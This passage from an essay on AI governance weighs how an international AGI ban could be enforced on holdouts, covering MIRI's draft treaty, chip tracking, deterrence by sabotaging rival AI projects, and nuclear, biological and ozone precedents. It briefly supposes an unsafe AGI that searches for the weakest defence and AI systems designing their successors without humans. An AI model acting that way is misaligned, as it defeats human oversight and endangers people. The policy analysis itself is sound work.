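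A permanent American halt would probably slow the Chinese companies noticeably, so six months looks too short as an estimate of the delay to AGI unless AGI is already close. The estimate of a couple of years for a joint American and Chinese halt may be an even bigger underestimate. Much of the world's open-weight development happens in China, so the remaining actors would lose both the leaders' discoveries and most of their supply of new open models. They would still reach AGI eventually if progress continued at all. Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that export controls delay a restricted actor from reaching a fixed threshold but don't prevent it, at least as long as the actor's chips and methods keep improving exponentially.

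### Defence instead of policing

If society could withstand whatever the latecomers build, nobody would need to stop them. Scher and colleagues cite Bernardi and colleagues (2025) and others who propose strengthening defenders early. Unlike policing, this kind of resilience doesn't require defenders to know who the holdouts are or get into their buildings, and the same precautions help against accidents. Societies manage most dangerous technologies this way.

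The lag between the best models and the open ones gives defenders what AISI describes as preparation time, in which those with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues add that large companies could defend by running more copies of a model, or running it faster, which would help even if a small actor had an equally good model.

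Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

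A recent experiment supports the critic. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so attackers could use them to find the holes. Faster updates would shorten this period, but every organisation slow to install them would stay exposed.

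Scher and colleagues answer the case for resilience by arguing that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are cheap to carry out and impractically hard to defend against. Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that someone with a fairly good model might design a toxin that even a much better model couldn't quickly find a cure for. Scher and colleagues accept that defence may win in the long run in some fields, such as the security of critical computer systems, but expect attackers to gain the advantage first. They also think superintelligence could create new kinds of weapons, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

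They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. This judgement requires less pessimism than it seems to. If ten dangerous technologies appeared, and defenders had an independent 80 percent chance of coping with each, they would have only about an 11 percent chance of coping with all ten. The weak point is the assumption that each failure would be catastrophic. Societies have survived many attacks they couldn't prevent, and limiting the damage may be enough.

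That reply works better against human attackers than against an unsafe AGI, which could look for the weakest defence itself and try again when it failed. Fogelson and colleagues note that people disagree about whether safety in a world with many capable AI systems depends on the average system or the worst one. If well-behaved systems can jointly contain a bad one, the average matters, and wide access may even make everyone safer. Only the worst system matters if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, as the first premise of the argument about holdouts assumes.

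The hope that stronger models will protect people from weaker ones also conflicts with a halt, because the leaders would have to keep building stronger models. If they stop short of AGI and a holdout doesn't, the defenders will have weaker tools than an attacker with AGI. They could still do a lot of useful work during the pause, such as repairing software and preparing for epidemics, but the performance effect would no longer favour them.

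Even imperfect defences would make policing easier. In the earlier example of 500 capable actors, police had to stop 98.9 percent of attempts. If society's defences independently defeated nine out of ten of the attempts that got past the police, the police would have to stop only 89.5 percent. Defences could replace the police only if they defeated about 99 percent of attempts.

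## How a ban is enforced on those who do not join

Police can only enforce a ban if they can detect violations. The most detailed proposal for a ban is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025. It forbids superintelligence, but its limits are low enough to stop development before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research. They want the halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

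### What the members agree to

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections and update the limits. The main limits apply to training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
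| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the compute used to train leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit and published many of them. Members couldn't withdraw those models, but they could forbid anyone from retraining them at large scale.

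Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. The draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

Large clusters are easy to find. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines that supply them are visible in satellite images. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, in case someone had secretly converted one. But 16 H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful electric shower. To find a cluster that small, the authorities would need sales records, informers and sting operations. The draft gives members 120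 days to declare all their clusters, but its timetable allows two years to find the smallest ones.

### Where consent ends

Only governments sign the agreement, and each member government then uses ordinary law to make its companies comply. Smaller member states did consent to the agreement, but the Executive Council can amend it without their votes. A member may leave after a year's notice, but must first destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to the council's control. After that it is treated like any other outsider, so leaving does not free it to build advanced AI.

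As a first step, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, unless members forbade that too. Scher and colleagues intend the refusal partly as an inducement to join, because a country that joins can keep using AI chips under supervision. Members are only declining to sell their own goods, which isn't force, but outsiders have no say in it.

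The ban becomes clearly coercive when its members act against an outsider's existing project. They would normally begin with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

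Any member could take these measures if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or about to start. The attack would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain it publicly, stop when the danger ended and annex no territory. Other members would be bound by their promise not to treat the attack as aggression, but the country under attack would not have made that promise.

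The draft requires weaker evidence than it seems to, because it presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If hospitals in a non-member country trained a model for medical diagnosis with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, members could presume that the hospitals were trying to build something able to destroy humanity. The technical body can exempt medical projects, but the hospitals would have to apply to an organisation that their country had refused to join.

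The council reviews each attack only afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, it presumably couldn't condemn a strike by the United States or China without that country's agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders and only have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts by others. Enforcement therefore depends on a powerful member being willing to take the risk.

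### How well chip controls work now

Governments have tried refusing to sell chips more than any other part of the plan. The United States restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, including China. Conditions for such restrictions are unusually good because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips use.

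Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, worth roughly $3 billion to $31 billion at the time. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16. A single data centre holding all 100,000 could reach the compute threshold of the proposed training ban in under three hours. The estimate is also too wide to help inspectors much in finding clusters of 16 chips.

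In 2026, Chinese companies' open-weight models stayed only months behind the best American ones, which also suggests that the controls slow a determined country without stopping it. This evidence is indirect, because the companies had other help besides the chips they could buy, and the controls may have made their work much harder even though they stayed close.

Export controls also can't stop a country from making its own chips. Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Under their agreement, inspectors would monitor Chinese factories along with everyone else's. If China stayed outside, the coalition would have to cut off the machines and materials those factories still import, and it would lose leverage as Chinese suppliers learned to make substitutes.

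A coalition may be able to enforce a ban on a third country more effectively than the present record suggests. Today, the Chinese government presumably has little reason to stop chips from entering China. Under the agreement, the United States and China would both want to keep chips out of, say, North Korea, and their police and customs officers could work on the same cases.

Better technology would also make a ban easier to enforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that chips report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known landmarks. This would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. Chips could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed their authorisation. Many existing chips could get such features through a software update, but Scher and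 colleagues note that owners could refuse to install it. They cite an estimate that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

### How falling costs wear the limits down

Even perfect chip tracking would lose its value if dangerous training needed fewer and fewer chips. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of *k* in log *k* / log *r* years. The table applies this formula to the draft's limits, using several of the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

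| A capability that now needs | Will need only | Years at 1.5x | At 3x | At 6x | At 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins | 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 chips, a cluster that spy agencies can probably find | 16 chips, the most anyone may keep unmonitored | 15.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 16 chips | 1 chip | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the computing power of most home computers. If the computing power needed for a given training run keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run that now needs 16 H100s would run on a home computer in about 3.5 to 4.6 years.

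Long before then, a small cluster could do the same work much faster. The 16 chips need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. After one year of progress at 3x per year, they could produce an equally capable model in eight months, and after two years, in less than three months. At 20x per year, they would need 37 days after one year.

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, and its director could do so immediately for up to 30 days without the council's approval. But to keep up with progress of 3x a year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips. Each reduction would guard against the same capability as before but require inspectors to monitor many more owners. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer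 computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

Some of this may come more slowly than the table shows. Progress at 3x a year comes from an industry that spends billions of dollars on research, and much of that spending would stop under a ban. Some evidence on algorithmic progress also suggests that small developers may gain less than large ones from better methods. But the limits have little margin if progress continues. At 3x a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

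### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues conclude that the limits can last only if governments also stop the research that erodes them. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a long halt work.

Sudden advances are a worry as well as gradual progress. The transformer design alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. Steady progress would give governments time to adjust, but another invention like the transformer could arrive without warning. Someone might also find an entirely different route to AGI that needs few chips, which would make the system for tracking chips worthless.

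The draft therefore restricts work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. It also restricts work on training AI across many scattered computers, because a developer could train that way to avoid inspection. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate, could continue if it didn't make AI more generally capable.

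Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance because few people can do the relevant work. They counted 2,708 listed authors or contributors across six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they work. American and Chinese auditors could also be based in organisations whose work closely resembles banned research, and whistleblowers would have a right to asylum.

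Given these numbers, a large secret programme would be hard to staff without anyone noticing. A small one would be much easier to staff secretly, because several million people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that developing an alternative to today's methods might require only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Inspectors who interview 5,000 company employees would miss a student who is not on their list.

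AI systems themselves may be an even bigger gap. The draft lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that those models can't do much AI research. That seemed reasonable in August 2025, but by September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors faster. If he is right, a small team could use permitted models to do forbidden research, and counting human experts would no longer show how much research was going on. Scher and colleagues recognise that it is much easier to tell whether a data centre is training a new model than what an existing model is being used for.

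Some checks don't depend on finding the researchers. Inspectors would examine the code for every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for unapproved methods, and could test the finished model. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, the technical body would know that research was continuing somewhere and could lower the limits. But a group that stayed below 10²² FLOP, or operated in a country that hadn't joined, could avoid these checks.

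Discoveries that make AI much cheaper to train would also be hard to keep secret. A researcher who made one by accident would have to report it to a research office in the technical body, to which every member sends a representative. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to the United States and China. The office would therefore collect the discoveries that a cheating government most wants, which would give a government planning to cheat an extra reason to join. The draft calls for secure handling of these reports, but some officials have to understand a discovery to ban it.

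The objection from freedom of inquiry would apply even if the system worked perfectly. Researchers would need to know what they may not publish or teach, and officials could change those rules at short notice. Improvements in general methods also help the applied work that the draft is meant to protect, so a cautious university might avoid both. It isn't clear that such rules would be constitutional in the United States. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could decide whether that law violates free speech.

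Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions can be narrow and that the United States already limits publication of nuclear research. But nuclear weapons research has always been a small field, while millions of people use machine learning in their work. Their stronger argument is that if the ban stayed in force without restrictions on research, governments would before long have to monitor ever smaller computers, which would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few thousand specialists.

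### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to restrain one another without first agreeing to a ban. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the capabilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking, and because each side would expect the other to continue in secret. They expect a state to attack a rival's AI project that looks likely to produce superintelligence, because the superintelligence could ruin that state whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

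A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training, for example by bribing an employee to tamper with the data. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not realise anyone had interfered. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Building a large data centre underground would make it harder to attack, but would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and employees could still sabotage it.

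The states would also keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues think even enemies could cooperate on this, since neither benefits if a terrorist group gets a model that can design a biological weapon. Their plan is otherwise much more permissive than MIRI's. States could keep improving AI as long as they didn't appear to be making a bid for dominance. The clearest violation would be letting large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

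In *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives only his own views, David Abecassis argues that a rival would have trouble seeing when someone crossed that line. AI could take over research gradually, so that no single step seemed worth an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals let inspectors in, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

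Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games he attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but he never saw an attack stop either side's AI development.

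The threat may also fail to deter, even when the sabotage would probably work. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues object that a state would lose its programme either by giving it up or through a successful attack, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid one (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

Let *V* be what a state expects to gain by building superintelligence, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *c* what it would lose by trying, from wasted money to further retaliation. The state does better by stopping only if *c* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*. Even if sabotage works 90 percent of the time, *c* has to exceed a tenth of what the state hopes to gain. If it hopes to dominate the world, that would have to be a very large loss. But *V* falls if the government comes to believe that its own superintelligence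 might kill it, so persuasion can make deterrence work better.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful without stopping a project. The rival would have to spend money on protecting itself instead of on research. A series of limited attacks would also show that worse ones might follow. They don't think the line has to be exact, and point out that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without specifying which attacks would bring war. They also expect a fully automated research effort to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Abecassis worries that it might happen much faster. No such effort has been completed, so governments would have to guess how long they could wait.

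Falling costs undermine this plan as well. Sabotage works best against a few very large data centres that are easy to locate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress in hardware and algorithms will probably make the standoff temporary. Once AGI needs only 16 chips, there may be no identifiable target. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff isn't meant to last for decades. They hope it will give states a reason to accept inspections, and it would then begin to resemble MIRI's agreement.

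*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, but vulnerable enough that rival states can spy on the projects and sabotage them. A company that protected its AGI too well could provoke an attack from a government that no longer knew what the company was doing.

### Which holdouts each plan can bind

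Neither plan needs the agreement of a weak holdout, but both have difficulty with a strong one.

| Holdout | MIRI's agreement | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Company in a cooperating country | Its government can shut it down | Its government has to restrain it or risk an attack |
| Small secret group | Can train only slowly, while AGI still needs many chips | Chip controls may stop it; threats may not |
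| State that imports its chips | Loses access to new chips, then faces sanctions and attack | Faces chip controls and sabotage |
| The United States or China | Has to agree and keep agreeing | Faces sabotage by the other |

The last row contains the weakest part of MIRI's agreement. Members keep their chips, so either superpower could break the ban quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ban's limit, in 12 days. The draft gives a member five days to explain a suspicious activity and 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council approves a visit. But approval requires both superpowers' consent, so a superpower under suspicion could block the visit. The other would then have only its own spies and the threat of force, as it would under deterrence.

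Scher and colleagues considered requiring the destruction of all AI chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. They rejected the idea because they thought the world would lose too many benefits from existing AI and inspectors could probably catch cheats in time without it. Alternatively, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, which would mean agreeing in advance to something very close to sabotage.

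A holdout with nuclear weapons is hard to compel because it can retaliate. The draft treats it like any other country, and Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. Taken literally, this comparison would justify an alarming risk of nuclear war. If a project had a 10 percent chance of causing such a disaster, a strike certain to stop it would reduce the total danger even with a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the strike had only an even chance of success, the risk of war would have to be below about 5 percent. A government that thinks the project is probably safe would accept neither risk, and the holdout might reasonably expect it to back down.

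Deterrence has the same problem, and it is designed mainly for nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence can avoid escalation only if the main powers share some basic beliefs about the danger. If one government thinks it is preventing human extinction and the other thinks it is losing a valuable industry to an unprovoked attack, the second has strong reason to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But they argue that a race without rules would be at least as dangerous.

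The safest way to compel a nuclear-armed holdout is to deny it chips before it has enough. This requires no attack on its territory, and a country that can't make advanced chips has no quick substitute. It could work against North Korea for as long as AGI needs thousands of chips. It would be much less effective against China, which has nuclear weapons and is learning to make its own chips, so MIRI's draft needs China as a founding member.

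## How earlier bans dealt with holdouts

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, sometimes for decades. The closest precedents for a ban on AGI are the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is also relevant because it was rich, technically skilled and willing to kill. Its failures give some idea of what stops a small group that nobody can persuade.

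| Case | How many could do it | What moved or stopped the holdouts | Physical bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 31 states at some time between 1939 and 2012 | Alliances, pressure and occasionally bombing; nine states remain armed | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium |
| Biological weapons | Unknown, perhaps every state that makes vaccines | Very little while the Soviet Union lasted | Hardly any |
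| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons | Very few private groups | Its own mistakes, then mass arrests | Dangerous strains of bacteria |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | A few dozen companies | Trade limits, payments and substitutes | Chemical plants |

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations (2026). The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons while they pursue disarmament, and every other party promises not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

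Many more states could have built a bomb than did. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries gained the capacity between 1939 and 2012, but only ten of them built one. One of those ten, South Africa, later gave up its weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) looked at intentions instead and also counted 31 countries, in this case those that at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired usable weapons.

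The spread of nuclear weapons also slowed. Six states had the bomb by the end of 1967, and only four more have built one in the nearly six decades since, most recently North Korea. The American history site Bunk recounts that after India's test in 1974, the CIA thought ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. The simple model of restraint would have predicted more attempts as more states became capable, but new arsenals became rarer.

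No non-state group is known to have had a nuclear bomb, as Bostrom notes when imagining how history would have gone if anyone could make one from common materials. The main reason is probably that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce. Carlson (2022) still considers the difficulty of producing them a major obstacle. Designing the weapon is easier. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists without access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb, and within three years they had a design that experts judged workable.

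Germany, the Netherlands and Japan can all make the material for a bomb, so scarcity doesn't explain why rich industrial states like them abstain. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, writes that everyone understands they could build a bomb quickly. All three are American allies. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, allies who doubt America's protection may build their own weapons, as France did, but most only raise the possibility in the hope of a stronger commitment. In the 1970s the United States stopped secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan partly by warning that it might withdraw its support.

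A state may also get some of the benefits of a nuclear bomb by stopping just short of building one. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other states are less likely to threaten or attack a country that has the capacity to build a bomb. If so, a state that abstains gives up less than it seems to, because it keeps the option of building one.

Argentina and Brazil show that assurance can work between rivals. Both learned to enrich uranium in the 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they created a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' plants, and neither built a weapon. Sweden is one of the better examples of persuasion. It belonged to no alliance, studied building a bomb for years, and gave up the idea in the 1960s after a long public debate, although American pressure played a part. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has presumably strengthened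 such decisions, because a member that builds a bomb breaks a promise, but the effect of a norm is hard to separate from the effects of alliances and pressure.

Sanctions and military attacks both have a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions, but Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite them. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. Syria's programme apparently never recovered, but Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which ended only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

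In a comparison across countries, Robison found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having a nuclear weapon and drops dramatically once it has one. A government that notices this pattern has a reason to hide its work and finish it quickly.

The attacks on Iran may be having this effect. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026, killing its supreme leader. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that the June 2025 attacks left much of the nuclear programme in ruins. But since then inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had told them about. In November 2026 the Assembly of Experts,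 the body that appoints the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran is still a member and officially denies wanting a bomb.

### How the technology spread anyway

The material for a nuclear weapon has become easier to produce over time, mostly because of better centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. They use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the older method and fit into much smaller buildings, so they are cheaper to run and easier to hide.

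Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s after working for a contractor there. Pakistan used them to make its bomb. Khan's network then sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also supplied Libya with drawings of a warhead. One man thus helped several more governments towards a bomb, none of which had taken part in the original research. Governments have also deliberately helped other countries develop nuclear weapons, and *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) argues that such help contributes to their spread.

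Latecomers also need less trial and error. North Korea went from simple devices to a claimed hydrogen bomb in six tests over eleven years, which Open Nuclear Network (2026) attributes to a "pronounced late-mover advantage". More countries may soon have the option of building nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering building their own enrichment plants because an American ban on Russian enriched uranium that starts in 2028 could disrupt supplies.

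But Khan's customers still had to build factories. Libya bought thousands of parts and never had a working enrichment plant. It obtained designs much more easily than the engineers and precision workshops needed to use them.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also made civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

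In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had no proof, and they learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, after it had run for almost two decades in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet government had publicly supported.

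The Soviet Union seems to have kept its biological weapons programme partly because nobody had reassured it that the United States had given up its own. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, openly and without asking for anything in return, but many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans had only hidden it. Neither side could check, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

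Inspectors would have had trouble anyway, because the bacteria and viruses occur in nature and the tanks that grow them also make vaccines. Nobody knows how many states could build biological weapons, but any country with a vaccine industry might be able to. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors with far greater powers than any ordinary treaty gives them needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. An important clue was that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, many times what its hospitals needed. Even without a true bottleneck, a large programme may be detectable from its purchases.

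States have nonetheless made little use of biological weapons since the Second World War. One likely reason is that the weapons work slowly and unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own troops, so generals gave up little by renouncing them.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum had far more money and talent than most violent groups. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites a Japanese government estimate that Aum's assets exceeded $1 billion. Its "ministry" of science reportedly had more than 300 members. The chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's.

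The cult succeeded with chemical weapons. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, describes a factory, disguised as a shrine, that the cult's engineers designed to make thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year. They bought the equipment openly. An accident had put the factory out of service by the time the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on five Tokyo subway trains in March 1995. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, the Matsumoto attack killed eight people, and the Tokyo attack killed 13 and injured more than 5,800. A fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020, according to Kuwait Times' *Japan victims voice fears 30 years after sarin subway attack*.

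Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons never worked. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on an earlier cult, counts ten failed attempts by Aum to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Members had collected soil, hoping to grow the bacterium that makes the toxin. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, estimated from members' accounts that the cult brewed 450 tonnes of liquid. Mice that received it stayed healthy, and so did a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned. The cult sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain, probably because it could not obtain a deadly one.

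Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that even if the cult had got past this stage, it would probably have failed later, because it also lacked the skill to grow the bacteria and spread them effectively. Danzig and colleagues suggest that biological weapons take more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones, which a trained chemist may be able to make from written instructions. Critics cited in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* doubt this distinction and think all laboratory science depends on hands-on knowledge.

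Even limited policing probably helped. The cult apparently avoided ordering bacteria from the laboratory collections that supply researchers, because investigators could have traced the purchase. It turned instead to soil samples and a vaccine strain, and Bleek thinks the lack of a dangerous strain is the most plausible reason for both failures. In 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police had not known about.

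The police then missed better opportunities. In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed its anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo, and neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in one day. Officials asked to look inside and the cult refused, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reports that evidence available all along, including suspicious chemical purchases by dummy companies, quickly pointed to Aum once the authorities looked at it. When the police finally planned raids, members of the armed forces warned the cult, which attacked the subway to disrupt the raids.

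Aum kept trying after its failures, moving from botulinum to anthrax, back to botulinum and then to sarin over about five years. A group like this fails only while the task is beyond its abilities, and the sarin factory shows how quickly that can change when the necessary equipment is for sale.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these bans. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and they later agreed to phase them out. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

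The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out by barring members from trading CFCs with non-members. The restrictions later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to countries outside the protocol. South Korea, whose factories depended on exports, joined in 1992, apparently in large part to protect its trade.

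Other holdouts joined the Montreal Protocol because they were offered money. China and India at first refused to pay to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. The protocol already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars, far less than AI companies now spend on data centres each year.

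A few dozen companies made CFCs, in large plants that governments could find. The industry also had little to lose. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

Some producers cheated even after every country had joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. Monitoring stations could detect the cheating because CFCs escape into the air. The ozone layer could also withstand a few years of extra emissions.

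### What carries over to AGI

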